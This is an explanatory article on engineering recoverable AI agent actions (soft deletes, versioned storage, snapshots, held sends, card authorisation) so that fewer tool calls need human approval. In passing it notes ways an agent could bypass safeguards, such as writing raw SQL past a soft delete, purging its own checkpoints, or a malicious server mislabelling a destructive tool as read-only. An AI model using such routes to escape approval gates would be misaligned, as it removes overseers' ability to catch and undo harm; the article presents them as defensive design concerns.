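# Making an AI agent's actions recoverable so that they need less approval

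## What a risk tier is and how a way back can lower it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it uses to carry out a task over several steps. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems whose steps have observable side effects, such as a written file or a sent message, which excludes chatbots that only answer. Some mistakes in these steps can do real harm, so many deployments require a person to approve certain actions first. Approval takes time, and making an action recoverable can remove the need for it, because someone can then undo a mistake in a few minutes.

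Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a shared project folder, and it deletes forty files that look like stale drafts, including the only copy of a signed contract. If its delete tool erases files permanently, the contract is gone, but if the tool moves them to a trash folder, anyone with the right permission can restore the contract until the trash empties. The agent makes the same mistake in both cases, but the trash folder leaves time to undo it. That is a fair reason to require approval before a permanent delete and to let a move to trash go ahead without it.

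The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests that each name one tool and supply its arguments, such as a delete tool and the path of a file. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems, a server offers tools that each have a unique name and an input schema, according to the MCP documentation on tools. A risk tier is the class a deployment gives to a tool call. It determines whether the call runs freely, runs with someone notified, or waits at the approval gate until a person allows it. Reclassification means moving a call to a lower tier because its effects have become recoverable.

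Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes a typical three-tier scheme. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and they run on their own. Notify actions are medium-risk, and they go ahead while the operator is kept informed. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and they need a person's explicit consent. Either condition is enough to require approval, so a trash folder removes irreversibility as a reason, but an action that is high-risk on other grounds still needs consent.

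AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway between agent and tools, before a call can execute, so that the rule applies even if the agent hasn't read it. The reviewer should receive a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

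### Five classes of reversibility

The AWS guidance relies on the word "reversible" without defining it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore, proposes five Reversibility Classes, each with a test for recovery and a suggested policy.

| Class | Name | Recovery criterion | Default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent, within a declared boundary | Run |
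| R1 | Restorable | The earlier state is on record, the acting party can write it back, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | Run, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A follow-up step can bring about a state that the acting party accepts as good enough, and its cost is limited and can be known beforehand | Ask, unless a budget approved in advance covers the cost |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
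| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence beyond recall and compensation | Never run autonomously |

An agent can't make an R4 call alone, but a person can still authorise it. A call with several effects is classed by the worst one, and a call the classifier does not recognise counts as R4. R0 roughly matches the AWS autonomous tier, R1 matches notify, and the other three match approve, so most reclassification is an attempt to move a call into R1. The permanent delete in the shared folder is R4. The move to trash is a candidate for R1, but it must first meet the three requirements for exact restoration.

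The earlier state must be fully recorded, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call. A trash folder that keeps a file's contents but drops its sharing permissions doesn't meet this requirement. The acting party must also be able to restore that state with the authority it already has. If only an administrator can restore the trash, recovery depends on another human and the call belongs in R3. Finally, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log can meet the first requirement but neither of the others. It holds the old values but gives nobody the power to write them back.

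The last requirement is hard to apply to a shared folder. A colleague who opens the folder and finds the contract missing has observed the change, and may already have asked the client for a new copy. It is unclear whether that colleague counts as an outsider. The preprint classes a change that only triggers a notification by whether the change itself is recoverable, and reserves R4 for content deliberately delivered to outsiders. It acknowledges that this boundary needs clearer guidance. A team that adopts the classes would benefit from writing down whom it treats as an outsider before a disagreement arises over a particular tool.

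### Restoration, compensation and holds

Restoration brings back the exact earlier state, as when the contract returns from the trash to its old place with its old contents. Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. Zhai and colleagues give the example of an agent cancelling a booked ticket for a fee, which leaves the traveller without the trip and without a full refund. A hold is a delay between the agent's request and its outside effect, during which someone can cancel the request. For example, an email might wait ten minutes in an outbox. Someone who cancels it during that time has nothing to undo, because the email has not been sent.

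Restoration and compensation can look alike. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, an agent creates a table whose rows number themselves automatically, and the undo step drops it. The user's table is gone, but the database keeps a small internal table, now empty, that it had made for the numbering. Few people would mind the leftover, but the earlier state did not come back exactly, and Waghmare and Sufi class the table-creating tool as R2.

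None of the five classes covers a hold. The natural way to include one is to treat queuing the email and releasing it as two events, with queuing classed as recoverable and release as R4. This follows the preprint's rule that no deployment may lower the class of a disclosure while it remains a disclosure. The hold helps by postponing the disclosure, so it stops helping once the email is released.

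Zhai and colleagues divide actions in nearly the same way, into idempotent (meaning actions that leave the world unchanged), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They trace the distinction to older work on long-running database transactions. They also argue that a better planner or a more capable model cannot reduce the harm from an action that nobody can undo, and that only changing the tools can, such as by adding a way to compensate or delaying the irreversible step. This argument for engineering recoverability follows almost directly from their definitions.

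*POLAR* (Kang, Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme that uses numerical scores. The system searches at run time for actions that would reverse a proposed call and scores what it finds between 0 and 1. An exact inverse gets its full weight *w*. A compensating action gets *w* × (1 − *loss*), so a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.2 give a score of 0.8. An action that is reversible only within some bound gets its full weight while the bound holds and zero afterwards. Irreversible consumption and external side effects score zero. The advantage over a fixed label is that the score changes automatically when a cancellation deadline passes, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

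### Why the tier belongs to the call

A tool call's arguments and the deployment it runs in both affect what anyone can recover, so one tier per tool is not enough. *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (2026), a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, argues for attaching the tier to the tool's definition, so that every agent that uses the tool inherits the right handling. The post has a point in opposing the habit of deciding the tier again for each task, since an email is equally hard to recall whatever the agent wanted to achieve with it.

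A general shell tool is the clearest case, because one tool name covers nearly everything a computer can do. *irredux*, an open-source add-on for the coding agent Claude Code, takes a snapshot of the working files before the agent acts and then prompts only for actions that no snapshot can undo. In an example from its documentation, the add-on does not prompt for a command that deletes a build folder, because the snapshot covers it. A command that overwrites a branch on a remote server would go through the same shell tool, but a snapshot of local files could not undo it. Arguments can also give a harmless-looking tool side effects. When Waghmare and Sufi reviewed their labels, an AI assistant proposed R0 for a browser search tool and missed an option that writes the output to a file.

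They give each tool a base class that reflects its broadest effect, then use ordered rules to lower the class for calls with narrowly defined arguments, such as a call to an edit tool in preview mode. A call that matches no rule keeps the base class. The rules should recognise forms known to be safe, not just check that alarming words are absent. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT looks like a read but can call a function that writes.

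Whether an action can be undone may depend on the deployment, even when the tool and arguments stay the same. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in their Chromium and Firefox tests but not in Safari. In a rich-text editor, it was lost in all three. The browsers were also set up differently, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the browsers themselves, but they do show that no single label for "close tab" is right for every deployment.

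A deployment can therefore lower a call's class by making its own arrangements for recovery. For R1, it can rely on a captured prior state, which is a copy of what the call will change, saved before the call runs. The preprint requires the deployment to declare what it saves, how it restores it and how long it keeps it, and to confirm the capture before each call. If the capture fails, the call returns to its original class. A copy of one private file does not justify a lower class for other files, payments or automation that the edit triggers.

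### What the protocol's tool hints leave out

MCP has its own risk vocabulary, and a team might hope to read tiers straight from it. The Model Context Protocol schema lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool:

- The read-only hint marks a tool that does not modify its environment. It defaults to false.
- The destructive hint separates tools that may make destructive updates from those that only add things. It defaults to true.
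- The open-world hint marks a tool that may interact with outside entities, as web search does. It defaults to true.
- The idempotent hint, which defaults to false, marks a tool that has no additional effect when called again with the same arguments.

The defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so a tool without hints is treated as destructive and able to interact with external systems. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, a client may typically auto-approve a read-only tool from a trusted server and show a confirmation dialog before a destructive one. The post also stresses that hints enforce nothing. The author of a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files, which is why the schema warns clients never to base decisions on hints from untrusted servers.

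Even accurate hints hold too little information to reclassify an action. A yes-or-no value cannot give the name of an inverse action, the fee for a cancellation, or the undo window, which is how long after the call someone can still reverse or cancel its effect. The destructive hint can be accurate both for a tool that erases files and for one that moves them to a thirty-day trash. The hints are also part of the tool's definition, so they cannot vary with the arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) interest group on tool annotations is considering six proposals, along with the idea of run-time annotations. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets the next version of the specification for 30 March 2027. Until then, an organisation that runs both client and server can put its own recovery fields in the free-form metadata that MCP allows on each tool,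 but off-the-shelf clients will ignore them.

Waghmare and Sufi measured how much the gap matters by comparing the hints with a registry they had drafted, which gives a class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They found usable hints for 481 of the tools and translated them into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other open-world tool became R4. The remaining closed-world tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The hints cannot produce R2. The translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools, or about a quarter, and for 61 tools the difference changed whether a call needs approval. Of those 61, 41 needed approval only under the hints and 20 only under the registry. Ten of those 20 were R4 in the registry but marked read-only in the hints.

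The hints may not have been wrong all 118 times, because the registry's labels are draft judgments made with AI assistance, and no independent rater has checked them. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, he settled on a class for 148, and only 75 of those matched the registry. R1 fared worst. The sample included all 31 tools with that label, and 30 of them moved to a higher class, 15 of them to R2. The review relied too heavily on AI suggestions to count as a correction. Still, two AI-assisted passes over the same tools hardly ever agreed on R1, which is the class that a recoverability project aims for. Much of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions about who might have observed the change and who could carry out the recovery. A reviewer of a proposed reclassification should expect to face the same two questions.

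### What a way back does not settle

A recoverable action can still be one that the agent had no right to take. If the shared folder belongs to another team, a trash folder lets that team restore files the agent deletes, but it doesn't give the agent permission to delete them. Waghmare and Sufi present reversibility as separate from authorisation and severity, and do not offer it as a substitute for either.

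An action can also do harm before it is reversed. If the contract goes missing on the morning of an audit, restoring it in the afternoon does not repair the audit. Effects can also spread beyond what the undo reaches. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a local file that someone reverts after its contents have gone out in a release, and argues for describing undo by its consequences, since reversing a command may leave its effects in place. The five classes partly account for this. Suspending a user's access and restoring it may take two clicks, but the preprint places every change of access in R3, however easy it is to reverse, and so keeps it behind the approval gate.

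## Making deletions and overwrites recoverable

Deletions and overwrites are usually the easiest actions to move to a lower tier, because a system can keep the old data. A team can change the delete call so that it hides the data instead of erasing it (a soft delete), or leave the call alone and save a copy first. In both cases, a reviewer needs to know how the restore runs, who can run it, and who can still purge, or permanently remove, the kept data.

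### A deletion mark on the record

The simplest way to implement soft deletion is to add a column to a database table, often a timestamp with a name like `deleted_at`. The column is empty for live rows. When the agent calls its delete tool, the tool writes the current time into that column and leaves the row in place. The application's queries have to skip any row where the column is filled, usually by reading from a view that filters those rows out. To restore a row, the tool clears the timestamp.

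Whether soft deletion justifies a lower approval tier depends on the permissions of the tool's database account. If the account can delete rows, an agent that can write its own SQL can bypass the soft delete. Permission to update whole rows is nearly as dangerous, because the agent could overwrite an order's amount and the soft-delete mark wouldn't preserve the old value. PostgreSQL and some other databases let an administrator grant update rights on a single column, so the agent's account can be allowed only to set and clear the mark. A scheduled job under another account can then purge the marked rows.

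The mark does not help with overwrites, which need one of the mechanisms described below. It also relies on every query applying the filter, so a sales report that reads the table without it will count deleted orders as live.

### Trash folders and Gmail's permission scopes

A trash folder does the same job for files and messages. Gmail's programming interface, for example, has separate methods for moving a message to the trash and for erasing it. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete* describes erasing as immediate and permanent, and recommends the trash method instead. That recommendation alone would not stop an agent from erasing messages, but the two methods also need different scopes, the permissions a user grants when connecting an app to an account. According to Google, the trash method accepts either the "modify" scope or the full mail scope, but the erasing method accepts only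 the full mail scope.

An agent whose credentials carry only the modify scope therefore cannot erase a message immediately, even if it decides to or is tricked into trying. Gmail enforces this restriction, so it does not depend on the agent's instructions or on its tools working correctly. Google tells developers to request the full mail scope only if their app needs to bypass the trash, and says less permissive scopes cover every other action. Those actions include taking a message out of the trash, so the agent can restore what it deleted without having permission to delete messages permanently.

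The modify scope still carries risk because it also allows the agent to compose and send email, and the trash method accepts no narrower scope. Developers who want an agent to tidy a mailbox without sending anything have to block the send tool elsewhere, such as at the gateway. A reviewer should also check the scopes on the credentials. If a developer granted full mail access for convenience, the agent may be able to erase messages even though its listed tools can only move them to the trash.

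### Versioned object storage

Amazon S3 is AWS's service for storing files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. If a bucket's owner turns on versioning, S3 keeps old versions of each object. Overwriting an object then adds a new version and keeps the previous one, as AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* explains. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* describes two similar delete requests. A delete request that names only the object adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the current version. Anyone who then asks for the object gets a "not found" error, although the data is still there. A delete request that also gives a version ID permanently erases that version.

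An operator can restore a deleted object by removing the delete marker. AWS's *How can I retrieve an Amazon S3 object that was deleted* sets out the steps:

1. List the object's versions and find the delete marker.
2. Copy the marker's version ID.
3. Send a delete request that names that ID.
4. Check that the object appears in the bucket again.

Removing a marker is a poor way for an agent to restore data, because it takes the same permission as permanently deleting a version. The two commands differ only in the ID. AWS warns operators to check that they have picked the marker, since picking a data version by mistake destroys it. In the web console, users must even type "permanently delete" to confirm this kind of restore.

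It is safer to copy the old version onto the object's own name. According to AWS's *Restoring previous versions*, the copy becomes the current version under a new ID, and every existing version stays in place. The agent needs permission to read old versions and write new ones, but not to delete any. The web console does not offer this copy, so a team has to build the restore tool on the command line or a software library. The team should also check that the copy keeps the object's tags and access settings, because exact restoration includes them. The same AWS page has a sample rollback program that deletes every version newer than the target. An agent should not use it, because it destroys any later work and requires permission to delete versions permanently.

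Restoring many objects at once takes more preparation. The console cannot undelete a folder, and AWS recommends a custom script for millions of objects because listing them can be expensive and time out. A reader commented under AWS's instructions that one of the bulk commands fails if a file name contains an apostrophe. If an agent is allowed to delete whole folders, the team should write and test the restore script before lowering the tier.

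Versioning can also protect files from an agent's shell commands. AWS's S3 Files service presents a bucket as an ordinary file system and requires versioning to be on. AWS says that deleting a file there places a delete marker on the matching object, so the old version stays in the bucket after a shell command removes the file.

This protection depends on the bucket's settings. AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* explains that if someone suspends versioning, new objects get a "null" version ID, and an ordinary delete request, which was recoverable before, permanently removes their content. A lifecycle rule, which expires objects after a given number of days, can purge old versions without any delete request. Permission to change either setting is therefore as dangerous as permission to purge.

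AWS offers several ways to restrict purging. An administrator can explicitly deny the agent's role permission to delete versions. A stricter option, described in AWS's *Deleting an object from an MFA delete-enabled bucket*, lets only the account's root user purge versions or change the versioning setting, and only with a physical or virtual authentication device. Removing a delete marker then requires the device too, which is another reason to restore by copying. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning*, S3's Object Lock feature blocks permanent deletion of a locked version until the retention period and any legal holds are removed, but S3 still accepts an ordinary delete by adding a marker. This suits an agent well because its normal delete call keeps working.

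### Snapshots and point-in-time recovery

A snapshot records a whole file system or database as it stood at one moment, so deleted data can be recovered without changing the delete call. Copy-on-write file systems such as ZFS write new data to a fresh place on the disk instead of overwriting the old data, so taking a snapshot copies no file contents. The snapshot keeps pointing to the old blocks and uses more space only as the live files change. To restore, an operator can return the whole file system to the snapshot, which also reverts everyone else's later changes, or copy just the lost file out of it.

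An administrator can restore many databases to almost any moment, not just to the moment of a snapshot. The server records every change in a log, and the administrator keeps the log along with occasional full copies. Suppose an agent runs a bad DELETE at 14:02:11. The administrator loads the last full copy onto a separate server, replays the log up to 14:02:10, and copies the missing rows back into the live database.

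Point-in-time recovery is a good fallback because it works even for statements that nobody prepared for. But it is slow and usually requires an administrator, which puts the call in R3. Even excellent database backups alone therefore rarely justify removing the approval gate.

An agent can also overwrite its own long-term memory, such as the facts it has stored about a user. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes these overwrites recoverable by combining a log with snapshots. Each write adds an event to the log, saves the entire memory as a new version and makes that version the active one. A rollback loads an earlier version without replaying the logged events. A user can request a rollback in ordinary language, and the system searches short descriptions of the versions for the best match. The search could pick the wrong version, so showing the user the match before restoring it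 would be sensible. ChronoMem does not reverse effects on outside services.

### Captured prior state and Planarian

A full snapshot saves far more than a single call is likely to change, so saving only the prior state of what the call will change can take much less space. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for remote databases and combines it with snapshots of the agent's own machine.

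Planarian works alongside the harness, the program that runs the model and passes on its tool calls. Planarian saves "statepoints", which cover local files, running processes, and the changes the agent has made through supported remote services. To show why these belong together, Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans up database records and writes a local report of its changes. If someone reverts only the report, it no longer matches the database.

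For local state, Planarian runs the agent's tools in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. It takes a snapshot between tool calls, in this order:

1. It waits for running calls to finish and blocks new ones.
2. It freezes the processes in the container.
3. It saves the processes' memory with a Linux tool called CRIU and takes a ZFS snapshot of the files.
4. It notes its position in the log of remote calls.
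5. It unfreezes the processes and marks the statepoint as valid, provided that every part succeeded.

To keep this fast, Planarian saves only the memory that has changed since the last checkpoint. CRIU can already do that, but it normally makes a full copy after each restore, because all the restored memory is marked as changed. Planarian clears those marks before the processes resume, and adjusts the recorded time of the earlier checkpoint so that CRIU accepts it as a starting point.

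Remote services often have no snapshot function that an agent can use. Planarian therefore puts a proxy between the harness and the MCP server. The proxy rewrites each request into a form it can undo, or rejects the request before it runs if that isn't possible. The prototype supports SQL operations on a database. Some databases, such as Neon and Dolt, have built-in branches or versions, which Planarian can use instead.

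#### Deleting 40 order rows

Suppose an agent is cleaning up after a failed import, and it sends a DELETE statement that matches 40 rows in an orders table. With Planarian's method, the call runs as follows:

1. The proxy checks that it can undo the statement.
2. It starts a transaction, a group of statements that the database applies completely or not at all.
3. It copies the 40 matching rows into a separate table.
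4. It runs the agent's DELETE.
5. It records the keys of the affected rows.
6. The database commits the transaction. If any of the three statements failed, it cancels them all and the orders stay where they were.
7. The proxy adds an undo step to its log, which puts the 40 saved rows back.

To restore the orders, the proxy first reverses any later calls, starting with the most recent, and then inserts the 40 saved rows into the orders table. It would undo an UPDATE by writing the old values over the new ones, and an INSERT by using the recorded keys to find and delete the added rows. Guo and colleagues call all of these compensating actions, but putting the same values back under the same keys is restoration in the stricter sense, as long as nothing else has changed.

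To roll back both local and remote state, Planarian stops the container, reverses the database calls, restores the files and then restarts the saved processes. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, so Planarian gives the harness a note about the rollback to add to the agent's context. Without the note, the agent might act as if the 40 rows were still gone.

A team that builds its own version should watch for three problems. If another user adds a matching order between the copy and the DELETE, then at common database settings the DELETE could remove 41 rows when the copy holds only 40. Comparing the two counts before committing would catch this, and PostgreSQL can instead delete rows and return their contents in a single statement. A crash just after the commit could leave the saved rows in the database with no undo step in the proxy's log, so someone would have to find them by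 hand. A copy of the orders table would also miss any order lines that the database deletes automatically along with the orders.

The rejection rule is stricter than necessary for a deployment with an approval gate, which could send an unsupported statement to a person for approval instead of refusing it. Either choice satisfies Waghmare and Sufi's condition that a call returns to its original class when the capture fails.

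#### Overhead and the assumption about other users

Guo and colleagues measured how much time Planarian adds. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, they recorded agents' tool calls and replayed the same calls with and without Planarian. In the tests of local work, they also compared it with a version that saves a full snapshot each time.

| Tasks | Added time with Planarian | Added time with full snapshots |
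|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Less than 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks, including rollback | 3% | Not compared |

In the system administration tests, Planarian took a snapshot after every tool call, which the paper describes as the same granularity as human approval. The overhead is low partly because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and Planarian does most of its work during those waits. Less of that work would fit into the waits if the model were faster or the agent sent several calls in a row. Each database request took 1.3 times as long with the proxy, but this added less than 0.3% to the total time because the requests were short.

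These results are good evidence that capture is fast enough to run before every call. It is less clear how much of an agent's work capture can cover, because the paper does not report how many statements the proxy rejected, and every other kind of service needs its own rewriting rules. A team with a calendar or billing server would have to write and check those rules itself.

Planarian also assumes that no other tenant changes the data that the agent can read or change. The proxy orders the agent's own calls, but it can't control a colleague's edits to the same table through another program. If the agent changes an order's address and a colleague then corrects it, restoring the old row would erase the correction. The assumption is reasonable for a database that belongs to one agent or customer, but it often fails for a company's shared orders table. There, the restore tool should at least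 check whether a row has changed since the agent's edit before restoring it.

### What coding agents' checkpoints cover

Many coding agents already back up files so that a user can undo the agent's changes. Anthropic's Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt, and the user can later return the files, the conversation or both to that point. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the same feature in its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents. The SDK backs up a file before any of three editing tools changes it. Rewinding deletes the files those tools created and restores the ones they modified.

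The main gap is the shell. If Claude Code deletes a file with a shell command, the checkpoint system does not track the deletion and cannot reverse it. Anthropic lists several other gaps:

- A rewind does not restore most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main one starts.
- Checkpoints normally omit changes that a person or another session makes, unless they affect the same files.
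- A rewind skips files that are symbolic or hard links, and shows a warning.
- Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

Anthropic's example code for the SDK uses two lines of settings to turn on checkpointing and automatic approval of file edits together. The backups justify automatic approval for the three editing tools but not for shell commands, so a team that copies the example should check exactly what the automatic approval allows.

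Other products save the whole project instead of tracking particular tools. Tabnine saves a snapshot of all the project's files in a separate Git repository, along with the conversation and the tool call that was about to run. Restoring the snapshot can therefore reverse changes that a later shell command made to those files, although a reviewer should still check which calls trigger a snapshot. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that also restores the entire working folder, including deleted files, but cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services.

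Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that cover more, including files, the agent's conversation and connected databases. Replit says the database is restored only if the user chooses to restore it. Someone who restores only the code can end up with a program that no longer matches its data, much like the stale report in Guo and colleagues' example.

The remaining differences mostly concern edits made by people and how long checkpoints last. Cursor tracks the agent's changes but not manual edits, and it cleans up checkpoints automatically. Kiro's command-line agent ignores files outside the working directory and removes its checkpoints when the session ends, so users can't use them to undo a mistake they notice after that. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, restores only the files it changed and keeps the user's edits by default. It also takes a snapshot before each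 rollback, so a user can reverse a mistaken restore.

A checkpoint feature can therefore justify a lower tier for only some of a coding agent's tools. File edits are a good candidate in most of these products, but a shell command qualifies only if the snapshot covers everything the command can change.

### The cost of keeping old data

A soft-deleted row or a message in the trash takes up about as much space as it did before. Overwrites can take up much more, because each one may leave another full copy behind. AWS charges its normal rates for every stored version of an object, and gives the example of a program that creates over ten thousand versions of an object by overwriting it every minute for a week. If the object were a 5 MB spreadsheet, those versions would take up about 50 GB. A delete marker takes up only as much space as the object's name, according to AWS's *Working with delete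 markers*.

Very long histories also cause technical problems. AWS recommends fewer than 100,000 versions per object, and S3 slows down requests to a bucket that holds objects with millions of versions. An agent stuck in a loop, writing to one file every second, would pass the recommended limit in about 28 hours.

Saving a full copy of the memory after every write, as ChronoMem does, uses the most storage. If an agent adds 1 KB to its memory 1,000 times, the copies take 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 KB, or about 500 MB, for a final memory of 1 MB. Copy-on-write snapshots avoid most of this duplication because they share unchanged data.

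Capturing the prior state takes more storage for larger changes. Forty order rows take up almost no space, but capturing the state before a DELETE that empties a large table means copying the whole table. A team can set a maximum number of rows for automatic capture and send anything larger to the approval gate. This limits storage and lets a person see the largest deletions before they happen.

For ordinary documents and database records, storing recoverable copies is likely to cost less than interrupting a person for every change. The balance is different for large video files or data that a program constantly rewrites. Soft deletion doesn't work when the aim is to free disk space or erase someone's personal data on request, so somebody must be able to delete data permanently.

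### Keeping the purge permission away from the agent

A deletion is recoverable only while the old data exists. If the agent can also erase that data, it can make a recoverable mistake permanent with one more call. Purging old data and changing retention settings should therefore require separate, higher-tier permissions, and the agent's own credentials should include neither. The agent still needs permission to restore data, because R1 requires it.

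| Mechanism | What the agent's credentials should allow | What they should not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion mark | Setting and clearing the mark | Deleting rows, or changing the purge job |
| Gmail trash | The modify scope, with sending blocked elsewhere | The full mail scope |
| Versioned S3 bucket | Ordinary deletes, new versions and reading old versions | Deleting named versions, suspending versioning, or changing lifecycle rules |
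| Snapshots and database logs | Requesting a snapshot and copying single items back | Deleting snapshots, or shortening how long logs last |
| Captured rows | Calling the database through the proxy | Connecting directly, deleting the saved rows, or editing the undo log |

Checkpoints on a developer's computer often break this rule. Tabnine and Cursor store them locally. If the agent's shell runs under the developer's user account, a careless command to clear out old folders could delete the project and its checkpoints together. Hermes has a command that prunes checkpoints by age and total size, which an agent with an unrestricted shell might be able to run. A team relying on these checkpoints can store them under another account, or run the agent in a container that has no access to them.

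Routine purging does not need the agent, because a person can set it to run on a schedule. For exceptional cases, such as a customer's erasure request, the agent can list what to remove and submit the list to the approval gate. After a person approves it, a separate service with its own credentials can carry out the purge.

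## Delaying sends, payments and orders so that they can be cancelled

Trash folders and snapshots work because the team controls the system that keeps the old data. The team doesn't control a client's mailbox or a parcel on a van, and once a client has read an email, nobody can undo that. The team therefore has to allow time to catch mistakes before release, while the message or order is still on a system it controls.

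### A queue of held actions

A team can build a hold by changing what the agent's send tool does. The tool no longer contacts the mail server. It writes a record to a queue, and a separate release service sends the message later. Suppose an agent wants to email a quote to a client:

1. The agent calls the tool with the recipient, the text and the attachment. The tool saves an exact copy with the status "held" and a release time, and tells the agent that the message is queued.
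2. The message waits, and nothing leaves the team's systems.
3. A person or a program checks the saved copy, for example to see whether the attachment belongs to a different client.
4. If the check finds a problem, the reviewer cancels the message. Otherwise the release service sends the saved copy and records the mail server's reply.

The saved copy must not change after the check. If the record holds only a link to the quote, someone could edit the quote between the check and the release.

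The system must also prevent an action from being both cancelled and released. The release service should change the status to "releasing" in a single database step that succeeds only if the status is still "held", and the cancel tool should change it to "cancelled" in the same way. Then only one of them can succeed, even if they run at almost the same time.

If the release service crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it may send the message again. An idempotency key, a unique value attached to each request, lets the receiving service detect a repeat and ignore it. Many payment services accept them. Ordinary email has no dependable equivalent, so after a crash someone may have to check the sent folder before trying again.

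The agent's credentials should let it add messages to the queue and cancel those it added, but not release messages, shorten the hold or contact the mail server directly. Gmail's modify scope includes sending, so only the release service should have it. A person or program also has to check the queue during the hold, because otherwise the same mistakes will just arrive later.

### Delayed email and recalled email

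Gmail can hold a sent message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds so that the user can cancel it, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. After that, the message can't be recalled (University of Michigan, *Recall an Email with Undo Send*). Thirty seconds may be enough for someone who spots a wrong name while pressing Send, but it is very little time to review a message that an agent wrote unattended. Google describes the feature as an Undo button for people using Gmail, so messages sent through the API may not be held at all. A team's own queue can hold messages for longer and works with any mail provider.

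Recall in Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, happens after delivery and tries to delete the message from each recipient's mailbox. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* says that the system keeps trying for up to 24 hours and reports the result for each recipient. By default it can remove messages that people have already read, and Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall* says that the default limit on a message's age is 365 days. Microsoft puts the average success rate above 90%, compared with 40% for the older version.

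That rate measures how often recall deletes a message, but deleting the message does not undo the disclosure. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) points out that the recipient may have read or printed the message before a successful recall. Recall also can't delete copies that a recipient forwarded manually.

Until recently, recall worked only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced recall between organisations, with a rollout planned to finish by early September 2026. It is off by default. The recipient's administrator must turn it on and add the sender's organisation to a list, so a team can't count on recalling a message to a new client.

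Microsoft's message trace marks a recall request as "Failed" even when the recall worked, because the mail system drops the request either way. The true result is in the details of the drop event, so automated recall needs to check there. Recall is worth trying after a mistake, but it does not justify a lower tier for sending.

### Authorising, capturing and voiding a card payment

Many card payments already have two steps. Authorising a payment reserves the money on the customer's card, and capturing it collects the money. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* gives the example of a hotel that authorises the full amount before a guest arrives and captures it at check-in. A merchant can use the time between the two steps to review an agent's charges, by having the agent's payment tool always request manual capture and a separate service capture the payment after a check.

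The authorisation lasts for a limited time, which depends on the card and on who started the payment. These are Stripe's standard windows:

| Card brand | Online, started by the customer | Online, started by the merchant | In person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 7 days | 4 days 18 hours | 4 days 18 hours |
| Mastercard | 7 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| American Express | 7 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| Discover | 7 days | 7 days | 2 days |

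An agent that charges a saved card while the customer is away may get the window for merchant-initiated payments. Stripe and the card network choose the window based on signs that the customer took part, so the settings in the request don't determine it. Some payments qualify for longer windows, including many yen payments in Japan, which merchants can hold for up to 30 days. The release service should therefore read the expiry time that Stripe attaches to each charge. Some payment methods, such as ACH bank debits and iDEAL, can't separate authorization from capture, so a team that accepts them needs its own queue in front of the payment request.

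If nobody captures the payment in time, Stripe releases the money and marks the payment as cancelled. An email queue with a timer does the opposite, sending the message if nobody acts. Stripe is also testing automatic delayed capture in a private preview. When a team turns it on, Stripe by default collects the money about six hours before the authorisation expires, so a missed review results in a completed charge instead of a lost sale.

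A void cancels a payment's authorisation before capture. *Reverse and refund payments*, from the payment processor Payrix, says that a void is permanent and removes the pending charge from the customer's statement. Payrix uses "cancel" for taking a payment out of the day's settlement batch, which lets the merchant put it back later. Stripe uses "cancel" for what Payrix calls a void, so a reviewer should check what a tool's cancel command does.

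If an agent charges a customer $400 by mistake, voiding the payment before capture comes close to restoration, whereas a refund sends the money back after capture and is a form of compensation. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, cancelling is free before the payment completes. After capture, Stripe keeps its original processing fee and may charge for the refund, and the customer usually sees the credit about 5 to 10 business days later.

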